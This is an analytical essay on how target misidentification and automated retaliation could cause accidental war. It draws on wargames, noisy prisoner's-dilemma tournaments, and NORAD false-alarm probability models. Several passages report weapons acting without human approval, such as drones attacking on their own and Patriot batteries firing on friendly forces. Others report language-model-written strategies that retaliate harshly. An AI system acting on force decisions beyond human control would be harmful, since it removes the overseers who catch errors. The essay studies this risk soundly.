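# Machine misidentification and automated retaliation as causes of accidental war: what wargames and simulations show

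## How a machine's mistake could start a war

An accidental war starts because of an error or malfunction, without any government deciding to start it. During the Cold War, policymakers worried that a faulty weapon, a false alarm or an officer acting without orders could set off a nuclear exchange. The worry has taken a new form now that armed forces use computers to recognise targets. A program may mistake a fishing boat for a warship, or an airliner for a bomber, and a weapon that fires without human approval can turn that error into an attack within seconds.

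The other country's response is much harder to predict. Researchers have studied it with wargames, probability calculations and computer simulations, largely because there are so few historical cases. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green wrote in *A Stable Nuclear Future* (2019) that there are no known instances of accidental war. The First World War is the usual candidate, but in *The problem with accidental war* (2023), Quackenbush cites modern research suggesting that governments chose that war too.

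### Accidents, misjudgements and choices

The same kinds of error can also make a war grow after it has begun. *Dangerous Thresholds* (Morgan et al., 2008), a study from the American research institute RAND, defines escalation as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one participant considers significant. It distinguishes three ways this happens.

A government escalates deliberately when it knows that its action will intensify a conflict and expects to gain by it. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to strangle the British economy.

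Inadvertent escalation happens when one side acts deliberately and the other treats the act as far more serious than intended. In late 1950, after repelling North Korea's invasion of the South, United Nations forces drove into the North. American officials had considered and dismissed the possibility that China would intervene. China had tried to warn them, but too subtly, and did not realise that the warning had failed. It sent in its army, and the war went on for two more years.

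Accidental escalation begins with an unintended act. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force bombed Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to begin the Blitz. Britain and Germany had already been at war for nearly a year, so the navigation error escalated the war but did not start it.

The categories overlap in practice. In August 1964 two American destroyers in the Gulf of Tonkin defended themselves for hours against North Vietnamese attacks that, historians now agree, never took place. The United States answered with air strikes, and Congress authorised the president to use force in Vietnam. The crews' mistake was accidental, but the strikes and the resolution were deliberate. Sceptics of accidental war stress this difference. Pottinger and Turpin (2024) argue that a military mishap may serve as a pretext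 for war but not as its cause. *Wars Are Not Accidents* (2024), published by the American think tank CNAS, makes a similar case by citing the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when American leaders held back even after Soviet troops shot down one of their spy planes.

The objection is sound where a leader decides whether to retaliate after a machine's mistake, but it is much weaker if a government has automated retaliation.

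Analysts often picture escalation as a ladder, an ordered list of actions from protest to all-out nuclear war. The strategist Herman Kahn's version had 44 rungs. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, finds the ladder useful for laying out options but warns against assuming that every crisis climbs it in order. States can skip rungs or come back down, and two opponents can believe that they are on different rungs at the same time. Conflicts also spread to new places and to new domains such as cyberspace. According to *Back to the Brink*, from the Hague research centre HCSS, not losing becomes a goal in itself once a crisis has started, so the trigger may matter less than one would think.

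### Automated responses and the person in the loop

An automated response protocol is a preset rule that makes a system fire, launch or retaliate under specified conditions. It need not involve modern AI. Horowitz and colleagues note that militaries have used systems built from if-then rules for decades, including in nuclear operations. Such systems are often more reliable than people in predictable settings but perform poorly in situations their designers did not foresee.

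Speed is the usual reason for adopting an automated response. Some armoured vehicles carry defences that shoot down incoming rocket-propelled grenades, and Paul Scharre, a defence analyst, says in Harvard International Review's *Evolving Technology, Confidence-Building Measures, and Autonomous Weapons* that these engagements leave no time for a person to approve the shot. Speed is also the argument for launch on warning, the policy of firing nuclear missiles on sensor evidence before any enemy warhead lands. Launching on a false warning would start a nuclear war, a far graver error than a vehicle wasting an interceptor on a bird.

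Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, describes three positions that a person can hold:

- **In the loop:** the machine performs a task, then stops and waits for a person's approval.
- **On the loop:** the machine carries on unless a supervising person steps in to halt it.
- **Out of the loop:** nobody can observe the machine and correct it in time.

The American Patriot air-defence system has a semiautomatic and an automatic mode. In semiautomatic mode, the computer classifies an aircraft or missile, queries it for a friendly identification signal and recommends what to do, and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system carries out every step itself, including firing. According to the Congressional Research Service, the US Army no longer uses the automatic mode because Patriot batteries have fired on friendly forces.

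Scharre's main point about these positions is that they affect how long a failing system runs before someone corrects it. The harm it can do depends on that time and on how dangerous its task is. If a faulty battery fires every ten seconds and its supervisor needs a minute to notice and shut it down, it launches six missiles. An operator who must approve each shot can stop after the first. With no supervisor, the battery may fire until it is empty, and other batteries running the same software may fail in the same way at the same time.

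A weapon's label does not reliably show how people use it. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes an American drone, the Altius, that can carry out a whole mission alone, but its operators reportedly still approve each attack. People can also have less control than a label suggests. The advocacy group ARI argues in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) that time pressure and excessive trust in machines turn a human supervisor into a rubber stamp. Ten officials building AI tools for the Pentagon, including some for identifying targets, answered a survey by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog. Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

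American policy does not require a person in the loop, as Horowitz (2025) stresses in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and a senior review of most autonomous weapons. It waives that review for supervised systems that defend bases and crewed vehicles or ships against very fast or very numerous attacks, when a supervisor has the least time to catch a mistake. Elsewhere, weapons may already have attacked without a person in the loop. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* relays a June 2026 report that ten Ukrainian drones, cut off from their operators, identified and attacked Russian soldiers on their own.

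### Five links from error to war

A machine's error has to pass through several steps before it becomes a war. They form a chain of five links, and multiplying them gives the number of accidental wars to expect over some period:

expected wars = N × m × f × e × s

- **N, contact:** the number of objects that a side's sensors pick up and have to classify.
- **m, misidentification:** the chance that a program or operator classes a contact wrongly. The dangerous case here is a false positive, a hostile label on something harmless.
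- **f, use of force:** the chance that a person or an automated protocol then attacks the contact.
- **e, counter-escalation:** the chance that the other side hits back harder.
- **s, failure to stop:** the chance that nobody halts the exchange before it becomes a war.

The chance of each step toward war depends on the steps before it. These chances multiply, so if one step is very unlikely, war is too, however likely the other steps are. Human judgment was such a step in 1983, when a Soviet duty officer decided that a satellite warning of American missiles was false.

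A crisis tends to make every link more likely at once, because more ships and aircraft meet, operators expect an attack, and leaders fear looking weak. Since the five probabilities are multiplied together, doubling each would raise the risk 32-fold. Figures from calm years are therefore a poor guide to the risk during a crisis.

Some errors can also lead to war in fewer steps than the formula suggests. At Tonkin, the side that made the mistake also escalated. After a false warning of nuclear attack, the use of force would itself be a nuclear strike and the reply would be close to certain, so avoiding war would depend almost entirely on f.

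Studies measure some of these links and assume the rest. A result about link e, for example, holds only for cases in which the earlier links have already failed, and the study may have been set up to make them fail.

### Why most alarms can be false

How far to trust an alarm depends on the classifier's accuracy and on the base rate, meaning how common real threats are among everything the system looks at. Misidentification looks like the easiest link to measure because engineers can test a classifier's accuracy on known objects, but those tests don't measure the base rate.

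Suppose a radar picks up 1,000 contacts, 10 of them hostile, and the classifier correctly identifies 95% of hostile contacts and 95% of harmless ones. On average, it will raise correct alarms on 9.5 of the 10 hostile contacts and false alarms on 49.5 of the 990 harmless ones, so about 84% of its alarms will be false. An operator who trusts the 95% figure and fires at every alarm would attack roughly five harmless contacts for each hostile one.

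The same classifier performs very differently when hostile contacts are common:

| Hostile contacts in 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false | Hostile contacts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 49.95 | 98% | 0.05 |
| 10 | 9.5 | 49.5 | 84% | 0.5 |
| 100 | 95 | 45 | 32% | 5 |
| 500 | 475 | 25 | 5% | 25 |

In open war, when half the contacts are hostile, the operator can reasonably believe an alarm, and the 25 missed attackers become the greater worry. A crisis falls somewhere between the rows, and nobody knows where. If operators assume the bottom row applies when conditions still match the second, they will be 95% confident in alarms that are true only 16% of the time.

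Better classifiers help, but when threats are rare, even a good classifier can give mostly false alarms. A classifier's likelihood ratio is its rate of alarms on hostile contacts divided by its rate on harmless ones, which in the example is 95 divided by 5, or 19. By a theorem in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a paper about predicting violent crime, a tool facing a base rate of 1% needs a ratio of at least 99 for even half its alarms to be right. To reach that ratio, the classifier above would have to cut its false alarms from 5% of harmless contacts to just under 1%. By a similar analysis in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025), an alarm loses its meaning when false alarms are expected to far outnumber true ones.

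The example is also optimistic in assuming that the machine is 95% accurate everywhere. ARI warns that a targeting program trained in one environment can make errors with high confidence in another. Little training data exists for a confrontation between two militaries.

If f, e and s are each one in ten, values chosen purely for illustration, the expected number of wars from the 49.5 false alarms is 49.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or about 0.05, which means a chance of roughly one in twenty of at least one war. If a protocol fires at every alarm, f becomes 1 and the expected number rises to about 0.5, which means a 39% chance. The classifier is no worse than before, so the whole increase comes from removing the person who had declined to fire nine times out of ten.

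### Three kinds of study

Nobody can run that experiment on real countries, so researchers substitute something for the missing evidence.

In a probability model, the analyst writes down an equation like the one above, estimates each term from records or expert judgement, and calculates how often a war should occur. This is the only one of the three methods that can give a risk per year, and it handles rare events and long periods well. It is weakest on counter-escalation and failure to stop, because the only records are of incidents that did not become wars. If 60 dangerous incidents have passed without a war, the true chance of war per incident could still be as high as 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The analyst can show how much the result depends on that chance but cannot get it from the equation.

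In a wargame, players take the roles of leaders or commanders in a fictional conflict, and researchers record what they decide and, often, how they argued for it. The designers usually script the machine's mistake so that it happens whatever the players choose. Researchers can therefore use a wargame to measure how people react to an accident, but not how often accidents happen. The designers may also vary a feature of the scenario, called a treatment, between groups to see its effect, such as whether a weapon has a human operator. The number of games is generally small, the players may not resemble real leaders, and they know that nobody will die.

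Simulations replace the human players with software, which allows thousands of repetitions. Some use programs that follow fixed strategies, so a researcher can vary one error rate at a time and measure how the outcome changes. However, the researcher has to assume the strategies, and two programs instructed to answer every attack will not make peace in any run. Other simulations assign the roles of heads of government to language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. The designers do not specify the models' moves in advance, so the results can surprise them. The results can also change with the wording of the scenario or the version of the model, and they are only indirect evidence of how presidents and generals would behave. They are more direct evidence of what would happen if a government took advice from such a system in a crisis.

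## Computer tournaments in which retaliation is automatic and signals are sometimes misread

The simplest simulations of automated retaliation use the prisoner's dilemma. In military terms, each side either holds fire or attacks without knowing what the other will do. If both hold fire, each scores 3 points, and if both attack, each scores 1. If only one attacks, it scores 5 and the other scores 0. Attacking scores higher whatever the opponent does, so two players who each follow their own interest will both attack and score 1 point each instead of 3.

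Repeating the game changes the incentives, because an attack in one round can bring retaliation in the next. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs for the repeated game and played them all against one another. Anatol Rapoport's entry, tit for tat, won. It holds fire in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move. It won again in a second tournament with 63 entries. In *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (2025), Knight, Campbell and colleagues recovered the entrants' original code and reran that tournament 25,000 times. Tit for tat finished first in 63% of the reruns.

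Tit for tat is about the simplest automated response protocol. If two countries both followed it, each would counterattack after every attack or false alarm.

### What one error does

If two tit-for-tat programs, A and B, have been holding fire and A attacks by mistake, B copies the attack in the next round while A copies B's earlier restraint. In the round after that, A copies B's attack and B copies A's restraint. They continue to attack in turn and average 2.5 points each per round.

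A second error can end the feud or make it worse. If the side due to attack holds fire by mistake, peace returns. If the side due to hold fire attacks by mistake, both sides attack in that round and every later one, earning 1 point each per round, until another error occurs.

Tit for tat plays out the same way whether A's weapon went off by accident or A's sensors misread B's last move, because in both cases A attacks an opponent that has done nothing.

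In the long run the pair spends a quarter of its time in each of four joint states: both hold fire, only A attacks, only B attacks, or both attack. To see why, let r be the chance that an error flips any given move. Without errors, each state leads to exactly one state in the next round, and no two lead to the same one. Peace leads to peace, mutual attack to mutual attack, and the two one-sided states lead to each other. With errors, both moves come out as intended with probability (1 − r)², one particular move goes wrong with probability r(1 − r), and both go wrong with probability r². For any state, the chances of reaching it from each of the four states therefore add up to

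(1 − r)² + 2r(1 − r) + r² = 1

So if the four states are equally likely in one round, they are equally likely in the next. Errors can also move the pair from any state to any other, so the probabilities of the four states approach equality whatever the starting state. The average payoff is then (3 + 0 + 5 + 1) / 4 = 2.25. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund (1997) give the same value in *Equal Pay for all Prisoners / The Logic of Contrition*.

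The result does not depend on the error rate. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit for tat's performance deteriorates drastically even when such errors, usually called noise, are arbitrarily rare.

The error rate does determine how soon the decline happens. Each move copies the move before it, so a move n rounds after the start is peaceful if an even number of errors occurred along the way. The chance of that is (1 + d) / 2, where d = (1 − 2r)ⁿ, and the average payoff in round n works out at 2.25 + d − d²/4. With one error in every 100 moves, half of the eventual loss has occurred after about 43 rounds. With one in 1,000, it takes about 435. The table follows a pair that starts at peace with a 1% error rate:

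| Round | Both hold fire | One side attacks | Both attack | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 64% | 32% | 4% | 2.76 |
| 50 | 47% | 43% | 10% | 2.58 |
| 100 | 32% | 49% | 19% | 2.38 |
| 200 | 26% | 50% | 24% | 2.27 |
| Long run | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.25 |

The even split holds only if a program mistakes peace for an attack as often as it mistakes an attack for peace. A military that feared missing an attack would set its sensors to accept more false alarms. If false alarms were ten times as likely as missed attacks, only one move in eleven would be peaceful in the long run. Both sides would be attacking at once 83% of the time, and the average payoff would fall to 1.26.

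When Knight and colleagues flipped 1% of all moves in the tournament, the share of peaceful moves fell from 75% to 65%, and tit for tat lost first place, finishing behind an entry by Otto Borufsen that had come third in the original. Borufsen's program mostly plays tit for tat but has extra rules for getting out of mutual or alternating attacks. Knight and colleagues point out that the comparison is a little unfair to the other entrants, since many of them would have planned for errors if the rules had included any.

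### Forgiveness and contrition

The first repair is to leave some attacks unanswered. Molander found that a certain amount of unconditional generosity restores cooperation without letting the opponent exploit it. Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund studied the same idea in 1992 under the name generous tit for tat. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, this strategy leaves one attack in three unanswered.

If a player's chance of forgiving an attack, g, is more than one third, an opponent scores more by attacking every other round than by keeping the peace. Such an opponent scores 5 when it attacks, because it held fire the round before. When it holds fire, it scores 3 if its last attack was forgiven and 0 if not. Its average is (5 + 3g) / 2, which reaches 3, the payoff of peace, when g is one third. An opponent that attacks every round averages 1 + 4g, which reaches 3 only when g is one half.

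With a 1% error rate, two generous programs average about 2.97 points, compared with 2.25 for two strict ones. Between generous programs, a mistaken attack leads to an average of two retaliations before one forgives, though about one mistake in eight leads to five or more. But generous programs do badly in a population of programs that always attack. According to Boerlijst and colleagues, they need some other strategy to establish cooperation first.

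The second repair, which the economist Robert Sugden proposed in 1986, is contrition. The program keeps track of whether each side is in good standing. A side loses its good standing by attacking without provocation and regains it by holding fire. Contrite tit for tat attacks only when it is in good standing and the opponent is not. If A attacks by accident, it does not answer B's retaliation, and peace returns after one attack by each side.

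Contrition works only if A knows that it made the mistake. Suppose A's sensors wrongly report an attack by B. A strikes back and counts the strike as justified. B sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates, also counting its strike as justified. A treats that retaliation as a new offence, and the two go on attacking in turn, as strict tit-for-tat players do. So contrition repairs an accidental launch but not a misidentification. Generosity helps with both, because a program that forgives at random doesn't need to know who was at fault.

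Boerlijst and colleagues also discuss a rule named Pavlov, which holds fire only if both sides made the same move in the previous round. It recovers from either kind of error, but only after a round in which both sides attack. Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared the three approaches and found that Pavlov was not robust. Generosity worked best against opponents that had not adapted to errors, and contrition worked better against opponents that had.

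### Strategies written by language models

More recent tournaments use language models as players. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) is the most relevant here because the models wrote each strategy in full before play began, much as a military would write an automated protocol. The researchers asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both released in 2024, for cooperative, neutral and aggressive strategies, then turned these into programs and ran matches of 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10% chance of flipping.

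Without errors, the cooperative strategies averaged about 3 points against one another. With errors, GPT-4o's fell to 2.62 and Claude's to 2.07. The formulas above give 2.25 for two strict tit-for-tat players at that error rate and about 2.74 for two generous ones, so Claude's strategies did worse than plain tit for tat, although they were written to be cooperative. They averaged 2.51 when the prompt first described a realistic situation, such as a negotiation over trade protocols, instead of a game. The wording of the request can evidently affect how forgiving a protocol the same model writes.

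Errors generally helped the aggressive strategies too. Willis and colleagues simulated populations in which high-scoring strategies spread and the others died out. In one version, where Claude had criticised and rewritten its own strategies, the aggressive ones took over in 16% of runs without errors and 37% of runs with them. The researchers suggest that errors make deliberate attacks harder to recognise, since an opponent can't be sure that an attack was intended.

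In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), the models instead chose each move as they played. Anthropic's Claude was the most willing to restore cooperation after an opponent had exploited it, while OpenAI's models kept cooperating with hostile opponents and did badly as a result. These tournaments included a player that moved at random, but no moves were flipped, so the results are evidence of how forgiving the models were, not of how they handle accidents. Trust seems to be hard to restore in general. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites earlier experiments in which both people and language models had difficulty restoring it after a betrayal.

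### Flash wars

The tournaments measure time in rounds, and a round can represent any length of time. At a 1% error rate, it takes 43 rounds for half of the damage to occur. That is more than three years for two governments that respond to each other once a month, and 43 seconds for two programs that respond once a second.

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, argue that if several countries automate their defences, one error could start a "flash war" of attacks and counterattacks too fast for people to stop. They compare this to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010. In their account, automated trading programs reacted to one another and amplified ordinary price movements until about a trillion dollars of share value had disappeared within minutes. The market recovered quickly.

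Some of the comparison holds up well. No trader set out to cause the crash. It grew out of how separate programs responded to one another, which testing any one program alone would not have revealed. The argument also depends on both sides automating. In the previous section's illustrative calculation, automating one side's decision to fire brought the expected number of wars to about 0.5. If the other side's counterattack is also automatic, the probability of a counterattack rises from 0.1 to 1 and the expected number of wars to about 5, even if people still halt nine exchanges out of ten.

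The comparison is weaker on how the crash ended. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in an important stock-index futures contract for five seconds, and prices then began to recover. Exchanges later cancelled many of the trades made at the most abnormal prices. Two hostile militaries have no equivalent authority that can stop both at once, and no one can undo their losses afterwards. Falling prices also help to reverse a crash by attracting buyers looking for a bargain, and mounting casualties have no similar effect on a war.

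Distance makes a flash war less likely than a flash crash, because ships and missiles take minutes or hours to arrive, which may leave people time to intervene. A battery also eventually runs out of missiles. Cyberattacks have neither limit. Hendrycks and colleagues describe MonsterMind, an American system revealed by a leak in 2014. The National Security Agency was developing it to detect and block cyberattacks automatically, and there were suggestions that it might one day strike back without human involvement. A government might even want automatic retaliation, since it could make a threat easier to believe.

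### How far the game resembles a crisis

In the prisoner's dilemma, every attack is the same size. A player using tit for tat answers each attack with an equal one, so a feud can last forever without growing. Real retaliation is often harsher than the act that provoked it, and the game cannot represent this kind of escalation.

Players in such a tournament also know only each other's moves. A government that suspects a false alarm can check another sensor or telephone the other side. This is better than random forgiveness because it lets a country excuse an accident without excusing a deliberate attack. But an attacker can also claim to have made a mistake. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) builds this problem into simulated nuclear crises, where an accident sometimes replaces a player's chosen action with a more severe one and only that player knows it was an accident.

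The long-run average assumes that the game never ends. If both players knew which round was the last, they would have no reason to hold fire in that round, then none in the round before, and so on back to the start. Axelrod therefore hid the length of the games in his second tournament. A government that expects the next exchange to be decisive is in a situation more like the last round than an endless game, so it gains little from forgiveness. A short game also leaves less time for errors to accumulate. Two tit-for-tat players with a 1% error rate have an 83% chance of still being at peace in round 10.

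The most important difference between these tournaments and nuclear war is that no player can be destroyed. A player that scores 0 in one round starts the next as strong as before. Suppose instead that every attack carried a 5% chance of general war. After a single mistake, two strict tit-for-tat players would have a 64% chance of general war within 20 attacks, and would be almost certain to reach it within 100 unless a second error ended the exchange. Two generous players would average three attacks, counting the first, and the chance of general war would be about 14%. Contrition would lower the chance to about 10%, provided that the mistake was an accidental launch and not a misreading. If the first mistaken attack is a nuclear strike, generosity and contrition come too late to prevent it.

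## Probability models of false missile warnings

Analysts who model false warnings of nuclear attack treat the launch as the start of the war. Of the five links, they therefore estimate misidentification and the use of force and assume the last two would follow. Although the leaders would choose to fire, the war would still be accidental because they would wrongly believe the other side had already attacked.

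### Seven years of data

Most of the detailed models use the same figures from NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks on North America. When sensors pick up a possible threat, duty officers hold a missile display conference to check it. If the evidence holds up, usually because a second kind of sensor confirms it, they call a threat assessment conference. The last step is a missile attack conference, in which commanders brief the president, who decides whether to launch. No American missile attack conference is on record.

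Marsh (1985), in *The Probability of Accidental Nuclear War*, a thesis by an American naval officer, gives NORAD's counts:

| Year | Missile display conferences | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 | 43 | 0 |
| 1978 | 70 | 2 |
| 1979 | 78 | 2 |
| 1980 | 149 | 2 |
| 1981 | 186 | 0 |
| 1982 | 218 | 0 |
| 1983 | 255 | 0 |

Marsh attributes the rise in display conferences to more sensitive sensors, more Soviet missile tests and new criteria for calling a conference. All six threat assessments were false alarms.

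Analysts differ widely on what counts as a false alarm. For 1979 to 1982, the table lists 4 threat assessments and 631 display conferences, while the political scientist Paul Bracken refers to some 1,500 false alarms in *Instabilities in the Control of Nuclear Forces*. Marsh counts only the threat assessments, whereas Linn Sennott and Brian Crissey, whose 1984 model Marsh criticises, counted the display conferences.

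NORAD has not released such figures since the mid-1980s, as Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013) point out in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*. Podvig (2025) describes documentary evidence of Soviet and Russian accidents as virtually nonexistent, although he is fairly confident that memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories have revealed the most serious incidents.

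### Alarms that outlast the deadline

A false alarm is most dangerous if staff are still investigating it when leaders must decide. The basic calculation uses the number of alarms per year (λ), the length of a crisis in years (T), the average time it takes to clear an alarm (y), and the time leaders have to decide (w).

Alarms arrive independently of one another and at a steady average rate, which statisticians call a Poisson process. Clearing times follow an exponential distribution, so most alarms clear quickly and a few drag on. The chance that any one alarm is still open at the deadline is then e^(−w/y). A crisis brings λT alarms on average, so the chance of at least one unresolved alarm is

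P = 1 − exp(−λT × e^(−w/y))

Suppose, for illustration, that a warning system produces 50 serious alarms a year, a crisis lasts 30 days, and staff need one minute on average to clear an alarm. The crisis brings about 4.1 alarms. With a six-minute deadline, each alarm has a 0.25% chance of remaining unresolved, and the chance of at least one unresolved alarm during the crisis is about 1%. With a three-minute deadline, the chance for each alarm is 5% and the chance of at least one is about 18.5%, or 18 times as high.

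| Average clearing time | 3-minute deadline | 6-minute deadline | 12-minute deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 18.5% | 1% | 0.003% |
| 2 minutes | 60% | 18.5% | 1% |
| 3.5 minutes | 83% | 52% | 12% |

Doubling the clearing time raises the risk as much as halving the deadline, because only the ratio between them matters. Doubling the number of alarms has a much smaller effect, since it roughly doubles a small risk. The one-minute row is optimistic because Barrett and colleagues put the average clearing time between 1 and 6 minutes, most likely 3.5, and 50 alarms a year is close to NORAD's quietest year.

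In *Accidental Nuclear War*, Wallace, Crissey and Sennott (1986) found that leaders in a superpower crisis would have almost no time to tell a false alarm from a real attack unless they were prepared to launch on warning, and that both sides probably expected to adopt that policy in a serious crisis. They estimated from NORAD data that, under launch on warning, a false alarm severe enough to trigger a nuclear attack would occur in about half of all lengthy crises.

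NORAD averaged 143 display conferences a year. At that rate, there would be about 12 in a 30-day crisis on the American side alone. If each has a 6% chance of outlasting the deadline, the chance that at least one does is about 50%. With an average clearing time of 3.5 minutes, the formula gives a 6% chance when the deadline is about 10 minutes.

An unresolved alarm does not lead directly to a launch. Marsh's main objection to the 1984 model was that Sennott and Crissey made retaliation automatic once an alarm had lasted too long, leaving out the people who check the data at every stage. The 50% estimate is likewise best read as the chance that leaders will have to decide whether to launch. It would be the chance of war only if they, or an automated protocol, always launched.

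### Requiring two kinds of sensor to agree

Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars track the missile itself. Something that triggers a false warning in one, such as sunlight or a flock of birds, is unlikely to trigger one in the other. In *Remarks on Warning System Specifications and Structures*, Turner (1969) examined how to correlate several warning systems and how this affects false warnings and warning time.

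Marsh compared launching on evidence from one kind of sensor, which she called launch on warning, with waiting for evidence from both kinds, which she called launch under attack, although in both cases the missiles leave before any enemy warhead lands. With six false alarms in what she counted as six years, launch on warning would put the president in a position to launch by mistake about once a year.

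For the two-sensor policy, she calculated the chance that a second false alarm would overlap with the first. An intercontinental missile takes about 30 minutes to arrive, and ordering and carrying out a launch takes at least 3, so the second alarm must begin within 27 minutes of the first. At one alarm a year, the chance of that is 27 divided by the 525,600 minutes in a year, or about 1 in 19,500, so a double alarm should occur less than once in 19,000 years. Marsh's table actually covers seven years, and using all seven lengthens the wait to about 26,500 years.

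Her estimate depends heavily on the narrow definition of a false alarm, because the alarm rate enters the calculation twice. If all 143 display conferences a year count as false alarms, and each stays open for 3.5 minutes on average, two will overlap about once every seven years. The overlapping alarms would be convincing only if they pointed to the same apparent attack.

Marsh's estimate of one double alarm in 19,000 years also depends heavily on the assumption that the two kinds of sensor give false alarms independently. If one false alarm in 100 had a cause that affected both at once, such as a fault in the computer that combines their data, then at one false alarm a year a double alarm would occur about once a century, almost 200 times as often as Marsh calculated.

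Bracken thinks the warning system handles isolated faults well in peacetime, but he expects errors to become linked when forces go on alert, because each side's precautions trigger the other's sensors. During the Suez crisis of 1956, American commanders received four alarming reports in one night, including one of unidentified jets over Turkey that turned out to be swans. The reports had separate and mostly innocent causes, but they looked like parts of one Soviet operation because they arrived together.

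A crisis can also weaken the two-sensor rule. In the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) to their paper, Barrett and colleagues quote the analyst Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to satellites, radars and strategic intelligence. Positive signs from any two justified high confidence in an attack. In a severe crisis, intelligence would already point to an attack, so a single false sensor reading could be enough to justify that confidence. NORAD was also prepared to treat the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have disabled it. Barrett and colleagues therefore count a single unresolved alarm in a crisis as equivalent to a confirmed one, much as Wallace and colleagues had done, and Sennott in the 1988 chapter *Overlapping False Alarms*.

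### From a crisis to a risk per year

Barrett and colleagues estimated how often crises happen and included false alarms in calm periods, both of which Wallace and colleagues had left out. They built a fault tree, a diagram that traces a mistaken launch back to the combinations of events that could cause it. Then they ran the model 10,000 times, drawing each uncertain input from a range of plausible values.

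In one model, the yearly chance of an American-Russian crisis is between 0 and 6%, with 2% the most likely. The 2% figure is based on one crisis in 50 years, the Cuban missile crisis. Alarm rates come from NORAD's figures for 1977 to 1983. Under the model's assumptions, a crisis lasts between 13 and 30 days, and Russia's warning system works like the American one. Both countries are also assumed to wait for warnings from two kinds of sensor in calm periods but to act on one in a crisis.

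Their main estimate allows for mistaken launches at any time. An alternative assumes that leaders would never believe a warning in calm periods. The results, as chances per year of a mistaken launch by either country, are:

| | Launch possible at any time | Launch possible only in a crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2% | 1% |
| Median | 0.9% | 0.3% |
| 90% range | 0.02% to 7% | 0.001% to 5% |
| Median if one country keeps its missile submarines far from the other's coast | 0.5% | 0.1% |
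| Median if both do | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| Median if both lower their alert level half the time | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The ranges matter more than the averages because a yearly risk of 0.02% gives a 1% chance of a mistaken launch over 50 years, while a yearly risk of 7% gives a 97% chance.

Submarines make such a large difference because their missiles can arrive within minutes. For land-based missiles in a crisis, Barrett and colleagues give the American president about 20 minutes to decide and the Russian president about 16. For submarine missiles, their most likely figures are 3.25 minutes for the United States and effectively zero for Russia. If alarms took an average of 3.5 minutes to resolve, 0.3% would still be unresolved after 20 minutes and 40% after 3.25 minutes. With no time to decide, every alarm would be unresolved. In 1985, Marsh similarly estimated that an apparent submarine attack would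 leave the president 2.5 minutes at best, and no time if the second sensor was slow to confirm it.

### The chance that leaders launch

Nobody knows how likely leaders are to fire when they believe missiles are on the way. No leader has launched in response to a false warning, and Barrett and colleagues knew of only one who had explicitly considered doing so, in Russia in 1995, after radar detected a Norwegian research rocket.

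They estimate the probability of a launch, p, from this record by first treating every value between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n cases without a launch, p has probability density (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ and mean 1/(n + 2). The Norwegian incident counts as one case in a calm period, so the mean for calm periods is 1/3. They found no comparable case in a crisis, so the mean for crises stays at 1/2.

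These very high figures rest on almost no evidence, and they directly affect the result. The model's inputs imply an average chance of a crisis of 2.7% a year. The average risk of a mistaken launch during crises is about 1% a year, so more than a third of crises would have to end in one. The Cuban missile crisis did not, though a single case can't rule out a one-in-three chance. Barrett and colleagues acknowledge that their method suits ranges better than best estimates and probably overstates some of the inputs. They also think the model may understate the total risk, because it omits many ways the system could fail.

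Barrett and colleagues use a statistical rule to estimate how often a threat assessment conference leads to a missile attack conference, and this rule has another odd effect. With fewer past false alarms, there are fewer cases of staff stopping one in time, so the estimated chance of failing to stop the next one goes up. When they reduced the alarm rate in the model, the risk fell by less than the alarm rate did. The effect comes from estimating a probability without any failures to count, so we can learn little from it about real warning systems.

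The absence of a nuclear war is only a weak check on such models. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without a mistaken launch would rule out a yearly risk above 8%, at 95% confidence. Both of their averages fall below that limit, as would risks a thousand times smaller.

Other estimates are similar. Barrett and colleagues compare their median with the engineer Martin Hellman's estimate that nuclear deterrence has about a 1% chance a year of failing for any reason. Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, used Bayes's theorem to estimate the chance of nuclear war during the previous 66 years, through a crisis, a false alarm or other accident, or the escalation of a conventional war. He put it at more than 50%, equivalent to at least 1% a year. These figures include deliberate wars, so they do little to confirm an estimate for false alarms alone. They also draw on much of the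 same small set of Cold War incidents.

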